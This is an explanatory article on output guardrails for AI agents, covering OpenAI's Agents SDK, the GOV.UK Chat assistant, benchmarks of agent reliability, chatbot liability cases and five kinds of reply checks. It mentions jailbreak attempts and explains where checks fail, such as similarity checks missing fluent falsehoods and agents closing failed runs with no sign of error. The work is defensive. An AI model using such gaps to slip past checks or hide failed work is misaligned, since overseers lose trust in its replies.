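# Output guardrails: checking an AI agent's replies before anyone sees them

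## What is an output guardrail, and where does it run?

An output guardrail is a check that runs on an AI agent's finished reply before the user sees it. The check passes the reply, changes it or withholds it. Developers use output guardrails in customer-service assistants, government chatbots and other products in which a language model writes to the public. The check is separate from the model that writes the reply, and it usually supplements other safeguards, such as written instructions to the model and screening of the user's question.

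### The parts

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing so that, given any text, it can compute a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. To produce a reply, the software usually picks one of these at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. This process, called sampling, can produce different replies to the same question. If a developer tries a question ten times and likes every answer, that is evidence that the eleventh will be good, but it doesn't guarantee it.

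An agent is a language model that can call tools in a loop before it writes its reply. A tool is an outside function, such as a database lookup, a web search or a command that issues a refund. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* divides an agent into a model, tools and instructions. The reply is the final text or data that the agent produces for the user or another program. It does not include the earlier tool calls or their results.

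A check also needs a policy, a stated rule that separates acceptable replies from unacceptable ones. Some policies are narrow ("no payment card numbers") and others are loose ("no financial advice"). A check tests whether a reply is true only if the policy requires it, so it can pass a false reply or block a true one.

A check can let an unacceptable reply through or stop an acceptable one. The catch rate is the share of unacceptable replies that the check stops, and the false-block rate is the share of acceptable replies that it stops. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 replies, of which 50 break the policy, and the check stops 45 of those along with 19 of the 950 acceptable ones. Its catch rate is 45/50, or 90%, and its false-block rate is 19/950, or 2%. Five unacceptable replies still reach users, so the residual error rate is 0.5% of all replies. Of the 64 replies that the check stopped, 19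 were acceptable, or about three in ten, despite the 2% false-block rate, because the agent wrote far more acceptable replies than unacceptable ones.

Neither the catch rate nor the false-block rate means much alone, because a check that blocks every reply has a perfect catch rate and one that blocks nothing makes no false blocks.

### One reply, from question to screen

Take a shop's support agent and a customer whose parcel has not arrived.

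1. The customer types a message asking for a refund.
2. An input guardrail tests the message before the model answers it. It might look for card numbers that the customer should not have shared, or for an attempt to trick the agent. If the message fails, the run can end here.
3. The model receives the message with its instructions and calls a tool to look up the order. The software runs the lookup and gives the result back to the model, which may call another tool, for instance to issue the refund. This loop can go round many times.
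4. When the model has no more tools to call, it writes a draft reply: the parcel is lost and the refund is on its way.
5. The output guardrail tests the draft against the policy.
6. If the draft passes, the customer sees it.

Because the output check runs so late, it works on the exact text the customer would read. It may therefore stop a bad reply whatever caused it, such as a trick in the message, a wrong record in the order database or an unlucky draw in the sampling. The check also adds delay, because it can judge a finished reply only after the agent has written it. And it runs too late to prevent anything the agent did in step 3. For example, if the agent issued a refund it shouldn't have, withholding the message about it does not bring the money back.

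### The output check in OpenAI's Agents SDK

The OpenAI Agents SDK, a software kit for building agents, follows this order closely. OpenAI's *Running agents* describes a loop in which the kit calls the current agent's model and inspects the output. If the output contains tool calls, the kit runs them and repeats the loop. If the model has handed the task to a more specialised agent, the kit switches to that agent. Once there is a final answer and no more tool calls to run, the kit returns a result.

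OpenAI's *Guardrails* describes three steps by which the output guardrail checks that final answer. First, the guardrail receives the output. Next, a function written by the developer examines it and returns a result, which includes a true-or-false value that OpenAI calls the tripwire. Finally, if the value is true, the kit throws an error and halts the run. The kit does not fix the reply or write a refusal, so the developer's program has to catch the error and supply what the user sees instead.

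OpenAI's sample code has a customer-support agent whose replies must not contain maths. When a user asks for help solving 2x + 3 = 11, the agent answers, a second agent checks the answer for maths, and the tripwire fires. The check is meant to stop such a reply even if it gives the correct solution, x = 4.

The developer writes the checking function, and the kit only runs it, even if it is mistaken. For example, the sample *input* check for maths homework on the same page has its condition reversed, so it trips when the message is not homework. The matching example in OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* is correct.

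A single run in the kit may pass through several agents, but output guardrails run only for the agent that produces the final output. OpenAI explains that different agents often need different guardrails, so developers attach each guardrail to an agent and not to the whole workflow. The rule also fits the purpose of the check, since only the last agent's text leaves the system. But if a reception agent greets the customer and hands over to a refunds agent, and the developer has put the guardrail only on the reception agent, the refunds agent's answer gets no output check.

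For actions an agent takes along the way, OpenAI advises developers to put validation next to the tool that has the side effect. The kit has tool guardrails, which run before or after a tool call, and it can pause a run until a person approves a sensitive step such as cancelling an order.

### GOV.UK Chat

The UK government's assistant, GOV.UK Chat, is an unusually well-documented case. The Government Digital Service, the part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) that runs the GOV.UK website, built the first prototype in July 2023. The assistant uses official guidance to answer questions on topics such as tax, benefits and driving. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches the guidance for relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question.

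Before the first public pilot, a red team (testers who attack a system on purpose) found problems that the developers did not think they could fix by rewriting the model's instructions, so they decided to check the answers as well. The developers weighed three designs in *Output guardrails* (2024), a Government Digital Service decision record dated 9 July.

The first option was to make a separate model call for each rule. Developers could then tell which rule an answer had broken and choose a different model for each rule, but every call adds cost and delay and counts against the provider's usage limits. The second was to put all the rules into one prompt and make a single call. This was cheaper and faster, but the model might fail on such a complex prompt. The third was to fine-tune a model, which means training an existing model further on many examples. The team expected fine-tuning to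 be accurate, but it needed a large training set and repeated retraining.

The team chose to make a single call to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of the time, after each answer. Their tests had shown good accuracy at lower cost than separate calls, and the pilot's deadline was also a major factor. They had done only preliminary work on fine-tuning, and they noted that dropping it would leave them without an evidence-based comparison. The evidence therefore supports the single call as good enough and ready in time, but not as the most accurate of the three options.

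According to the same record, the team wanted particular attention paid to false positives (false blocks, in the terms above), because these would restrict what users could do with the tool. They called misses acceptable "in a closed pilot". That priority is reasonable for a trial with a limited group of users, but harder to defend once anybody can download the product.

By October 2025 the assistant ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and the government had published an official description of it, DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*. The software first uses pattern matching to check each question for personal data, and rejects any question containing what looks like an email address, phone number or card number. A model then sorts the question by type to decide whether and how to answer it. The software retrieves passages from a store of about 100,000 pages, split into roughly 700,000 pieces, and the model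 uses them to write an answer. Another model call checks the answer for advice, language, tone and quality, and the user sees the answer only if it passes.

*GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, the Government Digital Service's documentation of its own system, describes how the checks worked as of April 2026. One model call tests the user's question for a jailbreak, an attempt to trick the system into an inappropriate or harmful response, and returns pass or fail. The output check tests the answer against a numbered list of rules covering, for example, personal data, advice on anything illegal and political rhetoric. It returns "False" if the answer is fine, or "True" with the numbers of the rules that the answer broke. Because these numbers show developers which rules were broken, they restore much of what seemed to be lost in 2024 with the single call.

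GOV.UK Chat's model uses tool calls to choose how to respond to a question, but it does not work through a task in a loop, so it is not yet a full agent. This makes little difference to the output check, because the check runs in the same place in both cases, between the finished answer and the screen.

### What the pilot figures measure

Two public pilots followed, one on the web with 10,136 users and one in the GOV.UK app with 641. Users asked about 26,500 questions in total. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76% at the earliest benchmark to 90%, that the safeguards stopped all 508 jailbreak attempts, and that answers took 10.7 seconds on average. None of these figures measures the output check alone.

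Accuracy is a score for the whole system. Subject experts and automated tools graded the answers, and an answer counted as accurate only if it met all the standards of published GOV.UK content. Many answers failed because they dealt with only part of the question. The team credits the rise to its data scientists' work and to better underlying models. According to the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), the data scientists cleaned the source data, improved retrieval, added a step for sorting questions and rewrote the instructions, which they say improved accuracy significantly. The output check may have contributed by withholding some bad answers, but nobody has measured how much.

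The jailbreak figure comes closer, but it also reflects several defences at once. An attempt could fail at the input check, at the sorting step, through the model's own refusal or at the output check, and the total does not show how many reached the output check. The 508 would also leave out any attempt that nobody recognised. Even at face value, no successes in 508 attempts does not rule out a small success rate. If the attempts were independent and alike, a true success rate of about 0.6% would still produce no successes in 508 attempts one time in twenty. New attackers may also differ from the old ones. Before the first pilot, the team wrote in the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat* (2024) that jailbreaking "remains a possibility". DSIT reports that outside security assessors found the system resilient overall but said that nobody could guarantee that every attempt would fail.

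The 10.7 seconds cover the whole time from question to answer, including the check. The Government Digital Service attributes the slowness to newer models, which were more powerful but slower than earlier versions.

A fourth figure, an answer rate of 88% for questions within the assistant's scope, doesn't measure false blocks, because a question can also go unanswered when retrieval finds nothing useful or the sorting step turns it away. To get a catch rate and a false-block rate, the team would have to collect draft answers from before the check, have people label whether each one breaks the policy, and compare those labels with the check's decisions. The published pilot results don't include this comparison.

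### Since the launch

The assistant became available to all GOV.UK app users on 26 March 2026, without publicity, and launched officially on 14 May. By then more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions, and performance matched the recent pilot, according to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). By July the app had passed 600,000 downloads and thousands of people were using the chat feature, according to the agency's *GOV.UK app* (2026). In August the team still called the assistant experimental. The agency's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) describes opening screens that warn of mistakes and encourage users to check each answer against its sources.

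Outside testers have since encountered both kinds of outcome that the pilot figures don't measure. Ruby Flanagan of the consumer organisation Which? asked how to reduce inheritance tax on an estate. She got plain refusals on her first two attempts and, on the third, a notice that the response did not meet the content guidelines because it might be "unclear or misleading" or might amount to professional advice. The output check seems to have blocked an answer to an ordinary question. Whether it was a false block depends on the withheld answer, which Flanagan never saw, and on how broadly the policy defines advice.

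The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG) tested the assistant in May and found errors that got through. Its testers asked whether capital gains tax would be due if someone gave a house to their sister, and the assistant said no, but the law generally treats such a gift as a disposal at market value, so tax may well be due. *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (LITRG, 2026) also describes a confident "No" to a pensioner who asked about repaying a winter fuel payment, which would be wrong if the pensioner had enough other income. The group's small sample, all on tax, suggested an accuracy below 90%. An output check that looks for personal data, political rhetoric and improper advice is unlikely to stop a fluent, polite but wrong answer about capital gains tax.

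The design is due to change again. In March 2027, the Government Digital Service plans to have GOV.UK Chat answer questions with "agentic loops", which would make it an agent in the full sense, and show each answer as soon as its first part is ready, according to the project's roadmap entry, *GOV.UK app*. There would be no finished answer to check when the first part appears, and the agency has said that some of its guardrails will need a redesign.

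## How often does a capable model still get a reply wrong, and what does a wrong reply cost?

GOV.UK Chat's 90% accuracy is an average over many questions, so it does not show whether someone who asks the same question twice will get a good answer both times. Researchers who test agents now measure both how often a single attempt succeeds and how often many attempts all succeed. The second figure is usually much lower.

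### Average success and success every time

Suppose testers give an agent a set of tasks and run it on each task several times, starting from scratch each time. They can summarise the results with three measures:

- pass@1 is the share of single attempts that succeed, averaged over all the tasks.
- pass@k is the share of tasks on which at least one of k attempts succeeds.
- pass^k is the share of tasks on which all k attempts succeed.

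If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and the chance that all k succeed is p^k. Testers estimate both chances for each task, then average each over the tasks.

Take two imaginary agents and ten tasks. A steady agent always succeeds on six of the tasks and always fails on the other four. An erratic agent has a 60% chance of success on every task. Both have a pass@1 of 60%, but five attempts at each task separate them:

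| | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady agent | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Erratic agent | 60% | 99% | 8% |

The right measure depends on the use. Pass@5 matters to a programmer who can test five attempts and keep the one that works. A shop should care more about pass^k, because each customer gets only one reply and many customers ask the same thing.

The steady agent's failures are also easier to find, because one test run of each task exposes all of them. The erratic agent may pass a task in the developer's test and fail it the next day.

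### Twenty runs at each of 507 business tasks

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) applied these measures to office work. The researchers, from Microsoft and four US universities, built a test called Thinkingbox with 507 tasks in five settings: an online shop, a hotel-booking company, a car insurer, a digital bank's IT desk and a consulting firm's staff support. Each task starts with a message from a customer or employee. A small language model with a fixed set of facts then writes that person's later messages. The agent must ask for any missing information, follow a written policy of roughly 900 to 3,700 words, and use tools to look up and change records.

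At the end of each run, software compares the database with the single correct result for that task. The agent fails if it missed a change, entered a wrong value or changed something it shouldn't have. Each model attempted each task 20 times, for a total of 10,140 runs per model. The table gives results for six of the 18 models.

| Model | pass@1 | pass^20 | Tasks passed in all 20 runs | Tasks passed in some runs | Tasks never passed |
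|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 47.53% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 30.62% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 61.91% | 22.00% | 82 | 358 | 67 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 46.89% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 17.60% | 68 | 408 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.09% | 15.53% | 70 | 215 | 222 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same average, but GPT-6 Astra passed 231 tasks every time and Kimi-K3 only 68. Kimi-K3 passed nearly all the tasks at least once, so it is closer to the erratic agent in the example above, while GPT-6 Astra is closer to the steady one.

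Most figures in the pass^20 column are slightly higher than the share of tasks passed in all 20 runs. Li and colleagues estimate them by raising each task's observed success rate to the 20th power, so a task that a model passed 19 times out of 20 still adds 0.36 of a task to the total. The figure for Claude Opus 5, however, is exactly 241 out of 507, so it seems to include only tasks passed in all 20 runs. If we count only those tasks for both models, Claude Opus 5 scores 47.5% and GPT-6 Astra 45.6%.

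These numbers measure success on hard tasks, not the share of everyday replies that are unacceptable, so GPT-6 Astra's pass@1 of 58% does not mean that 42% of its replies are bad. The tasks need several correct steps in a row, and the researchers do not present them as a representative sample of office work. On 477 of the 507 tasks, the grading also ignores the agent's final message. An agent can therefore pass after issuing the right refund and telling the customer the wrong amount. An agent that honestly reports that it could not finish will fail, even though an output check would have no reason to stop that reply.

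Some failures may not be the agent's fault. In an audit of 19,390 messages from the simulated users, two language models flagged 6.3% as containing an unsupported or contradictory claim that could matter to the task. Human reviewers checked a sample of those flags and agreed with only about half, so the true share is probably lower.

Pass rates also vary widely between kinds of work, which an average hides. Claude Opus 5 passed 81% of its runs in the online shop but 50% in hotel booking. The older Claude Opus 4.6 passed 69% in the shop and 8% in car insurance. A developer who has tested an agent on refunds therefore knows little about how it will handle insurance claims.

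Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs by 12 models. In 85% of them, the agent had finished normally, with a closing message and no open question. In 67%, it had also changed some record, and the last tool response contained no explicit error. A person or an output check that saw only the closing message would often have had no sign that anything was wrong.

On average across models, 80% of failed runs contained a tool error or an unsuccessful lookup from which the agent never recovered. For GPT-6 Astra, the share was 97%. When a failed run fit more than one failure label, the researchers gave this one priority, so the percentages show how common such errors were in failed runs, not how many failures they caused.

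### Why a second attempt can fail

Random sampling of words is an obvious possible cause of inconsistent results, and developers can largely turn it off by making the model always pick the most probable next word. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this helps, using agents that operate a desktop computer and a set of tasks called OSWorld. One strong agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-5, succeeded at least once in ten attempts on about 78% of the tasks, but all ten times on only about 36%.

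The researchers turned off sampling in three smaller models and ran each task three times. Pass^3 rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but it fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a Qwen model. Even without sampling, all three models scored lower on pass^3 than on pass@1. A computer's state can differ slightly from run to run, and small differences can lead an agent to act differently. When the researchers made cosmetic changes to the screen, Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass^3 dropped from 61.2% to 55.7%.

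Clearer instructions helped more consistently. When the researchers rewrote the tasks to state exactly what counted as success, pass^3 rose from 45.4% to 57.6% for GPT-5 and from 61.2% to 67.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. They took the missing details from the grading scripts, which an ordinary user would not have. Some apparent unreliability therefore comes from vague requests, which an agent may reasonably interpret in different ways on different runs, satisfying a strict grader only some of the time.

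### Has reliability kept up with accuracy?

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, looked at the trend over time. Their Princeton study, published at the machine-learning conference ICML, covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. It borrows four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

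- Consistency is whether the agent gets the same outcome, by similar steps and at similar cost, when it repeats a task.
- Robustness is whether it still succeeds when a tool breaks, a data format changes or the user rephrases the request.
- Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right.
- Safety is how often the agent breaks the rules set for it, and how serious the violations are.

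The researchers ran each task five times, then repeated the tests with reworded instructions, altered formats and deliberately broken tools. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of general research tasks that involve web browsing and files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service. They left out τ-bench's other 24 airline tasks, in which earlier work had found errors.

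One of the consistency measures is strict, scoring a task with success rate p as (2p − 1)². An agent scores 1 on a task if it always succeeds, 0 if it succeeds half the time, and only 0.36 if it succeeds four times out of five. It also scores 1 if it always fails, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy.

Over 24 months of releases, the models became much more accurate, but their overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, but excludes safety because an average could hide a rare but severe failure.

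Recent models predicted their own success more accurately and broke fewer rules, although wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation on τ-bench. Consistency, however, stayed low. Most models still performed well when tools failed, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. This matters in a public product because customers phrase the same question in different ways.

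Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge limits to their study, including its narrow range of tasks and its use of only one agent design per benchmark. The choice of measures also affects the result. The newest models tested were from the generation of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and Thinkingbox gives some evidence that consistency has improved since then.

Between Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 5, average success on Thinkingbox roughly doubled, while the number of tasks passed in all 20 runs rose from 70 to 241. Between GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-6 Astra, average success fell slightly, but the number of tasks passed in every run rose from 82 to 231. The number of tasks never passed also rose, from 67 to 147. Even so, 231 tasks that pass every time are more useful to a developer than 358 that pass only sometimes, because the developer can rely on them.

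The Princeton finding about consistency may therefore be out of date for the newest models, at least on structured business tasks. Thinkingbox does not test reworded instructions or stated confidence, so it does not show whether models have improved on those too. Even the two most dependable models in the test failed at least once on more than half of the tasks.

### A small error rate at 100,000 replies a day

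Most replies are easier to write than a Thinkingbox task is to complete, so everyday error rates should be much lower than the benchmark figures suggest. But a busy product writes a great many replies. At 100,000 a day, these residual error rates would have the following results:

| Share of replies that are unacceptable and reach the user | Per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 365,000 |
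| 0.1% | 100 | 36,500 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 3,650 |
| 0.001% | 1 | 365 |

Even at the lowest rate, only a little over one day in three would pass without a bad reply if errors were independent. The rate would have to be about seven in a million for a day to have an even chance of passing without one.

Ordinary testing can't detect rates this low. If a developer reads 300 randomly chosen replies and finds nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%, which still allows almost 1,000 bad replies a day. To bring that limit down to 0.01%, they would have to read about 30,000 replies without finding a bad one. An agent can therefore look faultless in testing and still produce bad replies every day after launch.

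Very different faults can produce the same error rate. Suppose an agent sends 100,000 replies a day. If 500 customers ask whether they can return a sale item and the agent always gives the wrong answer, that fault alone produces an error rate of 0.5%. An agent that makes random mistakes in one reply in 200 has the same rate. The developer can find the returns error with one test question and correct it, but no single test question will reveal the random mistakes.

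Pass^k also matters in practice because many customers ask the same question. If the agent answers the returns question correctly 99% of the time, the chance that all 500 customers get a correct answer on a given day is 0.99^500, or less than 1%.

Many of these errors will be harmless, such as an answer that is too long or leaves out a minor detail. But two court cases show what can happen when someone relies on a single false answer or is harmed by it.

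### Air Canada and the bereavement fare

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a small-claims decision from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares in November 2022, on the day their grandmother died. According to the chatbot's answer, a customer who had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to the airline's bereavement page, which stated that the policy did not cover requests made after the trip. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets between Vancouver and Toronto and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused the refund.

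An Air Canada representative admitted by email that the chatbot had used "misleading words". But the airline argued before the tribunal that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, and that Moffatt could have found the correct policy elsewhere on the site. It also relied on its contract terms but did not supply the relevant text.

Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, called the argument about the chatbot "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website, that Air Canada was responsible for everything on the site, and that customers had no reason to check one part of it against another. He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02. Air Canada said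 it would comply and considered the matter closed, according to Daily Hive's *Air Canada ordered to pay customer after airline's chatbot misguided him*.

The sum is small, but the chatbot may have given other bereaved customers the same answer, and each of them might have had a similar claim. Nearly three months passed before the representative told Moffatt that the company had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot.

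Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked, so the case does not establish that a language model produced the answer, which may have been prewritten. The answer's source made no difference to the customer or to Rivers' reasoning about the airline's responsibility.

### Google's AI Overviews and the two publishers

The judgment of the Munich Regional Court, LG München I (2026), concerns AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places with its search results. A generative model certainly wrote the text in this case. The judgment is dated 28 May, although most of the press reported it in June.

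In January 2026, a Google search for a Munich publisher's name and the German word for "scam" produced an overview that began with "Yes" and described the business as known for dubious practices. Google's autocomplete had suggested the word "scam". The overview listed features of the supposed scam, such as subscription traps and frequent name changes, and included advice on what to do. A similar search six days later produced a similar text. The publisher and its parent company asked the court to stop Google from repeating the claims.

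Google argued that an overview only presents information from other people's websites, and that Google should therefore be liable only if it ignored a complaint about an obvious violation of the law. It said users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI-generated information blindly. It also pointed to negative customer reviews of the publisher and noted that the disputed text no longer appeared.

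The court treated the overviews as Google's own statements because the model had summarised the search results in its own words and under its own headings. More importantly, it had connected the publishers with other companies when none of the linked pages did. The first source it cited, a law firm's article, did not mention the publishers. On the links, the court replied that a reader who gets a complete and confident answer has no particular reason to check it, and that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to.

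Courts have spared ordinary search engines a general duty to check the pages they list, because such a duty could make the engines unworkable. LG München I found that an AI overview is different, since Google can at least compare the text with the web pages it is based on. Google had not done so even after the publishers complained in early February. About a week after the complaint, a new search still gave a largely similar text. Later versions warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

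The court issued a preliminary injunction against most of the disputed claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It awarded no damages. Google had to pay 80% of the court costs.

The two decisions differ on how much a company's precautions matter. Air Canada lost partly because it had not taken reasonable care, so a company that could show it checked its chatbot's answers might have had a better defence. The German rule that the publishers relied on does not require fault. A check would have prevented the dispute if it had caught the false claims, but one that missed them might not have helped Google in court. The judges did not decide whether Google must check an overview before anyone complains, because the publishers had complained.

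The ruling may not be final. In a statement on 11 June, Google maintained that its overviews "reflect" information that already exists on the web (The Decoder, *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). Four days later, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported that the company was set to appeal.

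## How does a check decide whether a reply is acceptable?

The Munich court thought Google could at least have compared its overview with the linked web pages. Comparing a reply with its sources is one of five common kinds of check. The others look for fixed patterns, measure how closely the reply resembles approved text, apply a classifier trained on labelled examples, or use another language model to judge the reply. The five kinds need different information and miss different faults.

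Suppose the shop's support agent from the lost-parcel example drafts this reply:

> Your parcel is lost, so we have refunded £42 to your card. If the money does not arrive, you must tell us within 14 days or you will lose it. We will ring you on 07700 900123 with any news.

The refund is real and the phone number comes from the customer's order record, but the agent invented the deadline. The refund page it retrieved from the shop doesn't mention one. The shop's policy forbids phone numbers in replies, as well as any condition that isn't on the shop's own pages, so the reply breaks two rules. The example is imaginary, and the verdicts on it come from reasoning about how the checks work, not from running them.

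### Fixed rules and patterns

A pattern check receives only the text of the reply. It searches for strings of a certain form, usually with a regular expression, which is a compact description of a text pattern. An expression for British mobile numbers might match "07" followed by nine digits, with or without spaces. A reply that contains a match fails. The check needs no score or threshold because the developer decides what counts as a match when writing the pattern.

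This check stops the sample reply because it contains a phone number. It would miss the same number spelled out in words, or written with +44 in place of the first zero unless the developer had allowed for that. It would also stop a harmless reply that quoted an 11-digit order number beginning with 07. It doesn't catch the invented deadline, because "within 14 days" has the same form whether it is true or false. A rule against all deadlines would stop this one, but it would also stop every correct one.

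Fixed rules work best on things a program can count or compare. Some rules test whether a reply fits a schema, a machine-readable description of its fields, and others compare the figures in a reply with those a tool returned. Language models can be worse at such tasks than a few lines of code. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, sometimes miscounted words when it checked a length limit.

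### Similarity to approved or retrieved text

A similarity check compares the reply with some reference text, such as the passages the agent retrieved. A small model turns each text into an embedding, which is a long list of numbers. Texts about similar things get similar lists. The software computes the cosine similarity of two lists a and b, which is a·b / (|a||b|). The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and around 0 if they have nothing in common.

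*Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (Russo, Bombini and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that answers engineers' questions about European railway specifications. The assistant compares each finished answer with the retrieved passages, averages the similarity scores, and withholds the answer if the average is below 0.5. For example, an answer that scored 0.71, 0.64 and 0.48 against three passages would pass with an average of 0.61. The developers chose the 0.5 threshold after testing. They also screen questions in the same way, with a threshold of 0.3.

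In the first round of tests, engineers sometimes got the refusal message unnecessarily. Either threshold could have caused this. The problem eased after the developers improved the retrieval and rewrote the model's instructions, which suggests that poor passages were partly the cause. A good answer looks unrelated to its sources if the software has fetched the wrong ones. Russo and colleagues do not report how many bad answers the check stopped.

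The sample reply would almost certainly pass because it and the refund page are both about refunds, cards and lost parcels. Removing the deadline would barely change the score.

*The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) measured how serious this weakness is. To calibrate the check, Sinha scored about 600 answers known to be false on how far each departed from its source, using embedding similarity and two related measures. Sinha then set the threshold so that about 95% of these answers exceeded it. When Sinha made the false answers by swapping in answers to other questions, the check caught 95.8% of them and flagged no faithful answers.

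The similarity check failed on HaluEval, a collection of subtler false answers written by ChatGPT. It caught 94.5% of these but also flagged every faithful answer. The average score was 0.33 for false answers and 0.30 for faithful ones, so no threshold could separate them well. Even when Sinha lowered the target catch rate to 80%, the check flagged 90% of the faithful answers. On RAGTruth, a set of replies from six models, it flagged 88% of the faithful replies. A similarity check can therefore detect that a reply is off the subject, but it is a poor test of whether a reply on the right subject is true.

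### Trained classifiers

A classifier is a model that learns its policy from examples. Developers label texts as acceptable or unacceptable and train the model to reproduce the labels. Meta, Google, NVIDIA and others publish ready-made classifiers for harmful content, often called guard models. Most are language models trained further for this one job. A guard model usually receives the user's question along with the reply, and returns a label such as "safe" or "unsafe". If it also gives the probability that the reply is unsafe, the developer can choose how high that probability must be before the software blocks the reply. Otherwise, training sets the threshold.

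*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guard models on 5,000 replies in English and Chinese. The replies came from four small language models, two of which had been altered so that they rarely refused harmful requests. The best-balanced guard model, YuFeng-XGuard-8B, caught 89.4% of unsafe replies and wrongly blocked 14.8% of safe ones. Google's ShieldGemma models blocked far too many safe replies, while Llama Guard 4 and WildGuard mostly erred by letting unsafe ones through. A developer who installs one of these guard models without testing it accepts someone else's choice of how to balance the two kinds of error.

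About 45% of the replies in the test were unsafe, far more than an ordinary product would produce. If only 1% of 10,000 replies were unsafe, a check with YuFeng-XGuard's rates would stop 89 of the 100 unsafe replies and about 1,460 of the 9,900 safe ones, so roughly 94% of the replies it stopped would be safe. The false-block rate should be lower in practice, because many of the safe replies in the test answered dangerous questions, which makes them harder to judge than a note about a refund. The figures also partly measure agreement with three larger language models, because most of the labels came from a majority vote of those models. People stepped in only when the models could not point to evidence in the text.

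The guard models that explained their verdicts were poor at identifying the unsafe words. The best scored under 14% on overlap with the reference passages, so a developer could not rely on the explanation to find what was wrong with a blocked reply.

Whether a guard model stops the sample reply depends on the model's categories. ShieldGemma detects sexual content, dangerous content, hate and harassment, which don't cover the phone number or the false deadline. A model trained to detect personal data might catch the phone number. The deadline would still pass, because a reader couldn't see the harm from the text alone.

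### LLM judges

An LLM judge is a language model that receives a written policy and a reply, and decides whether the reply meets the policy. The developer can change the policy by editing the prompt, without collecting examples or training anything.

OpenAI's *How to implement LLM guardrails* (2023) describes an early method in which a model scores each reply from 1 to 5, using the developer's description of the unwanted content and a list of steps for assessing it. The program blocks any reply that scores 3 or more. OpenAI recommends choosing this threshold by grading a set of sample replies, counting how many are wrongly blocked and how many are wrongly allowed, and deciding which error would do more damage. The guide's demonstration forbids recommending particular breeds of cat or dog. OpenAI expected a request for general advice on owning a dog to pass, but the reply scored 3 and the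 program blocked it. The guide does not print that reply, which may have named a breed.

Researchers at Uber have published a more recent comparison. Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Guardrail*, considered four designs for keeping customer-facing agents to their intended jobs:

- An embedding check compares each message with stored examples of allowed and forbidden messages.
- A fine-tuned classifier learns from the same kind of examples.
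- An LLM judge reads a description of what the agent may and may not do.
- A hybrid uses embeddings for the clear cases and sends the rest to an LLM judge.

The researchers published ratings for these four designs but did not publish error rates. They rated the embedding check lowest for accuracy and the fine-tuned classifier in the middle, because its performance dropped on agents it had not been trained for and when the policy changed. They rated both the hybrid and the LLM judge high, but the hybrid had more parts to maintain. Uber chose the LLM judge for both its input and output checks, using Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model that answers with a single word.

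The researchers then measured how much the wording of the policy mattered. They gave the same judge different descriptions of four imaginary assistants and tested it on 2,000 messages, about half of them acceptable. The unacceptable ones included attacks and harmless messages that were out of scope, such as a banking request sent to a travel assistant.

| What the judge received | Catch rate | False-block rate | Out-of-scope messages caught |
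|---|---|---|---|
| General description of the assistant | 75.0% | 3.7% | 57.3% |
| List of allowed purposes | 90.1% | 3.7% | 83.3% |
| The same list, revised after studying errors | 95.3% | 3.6% | 93.5% |
| List of forbidden purposes only | 51.0% | 8.7% | 14.5% |
| Revised allowed list and forbidden list | 98.0% | 8.2% | 96.8% |

A list of forbidden purposes worked badly alone because nobody can list everything a travel assistant should not do. Using it alongside the allowed list caught a little more but more than doubled the false blocks. The researchers revised the allowed list in a single pass through the judge's mistakes, and saw similar gains on messages they had set aside.

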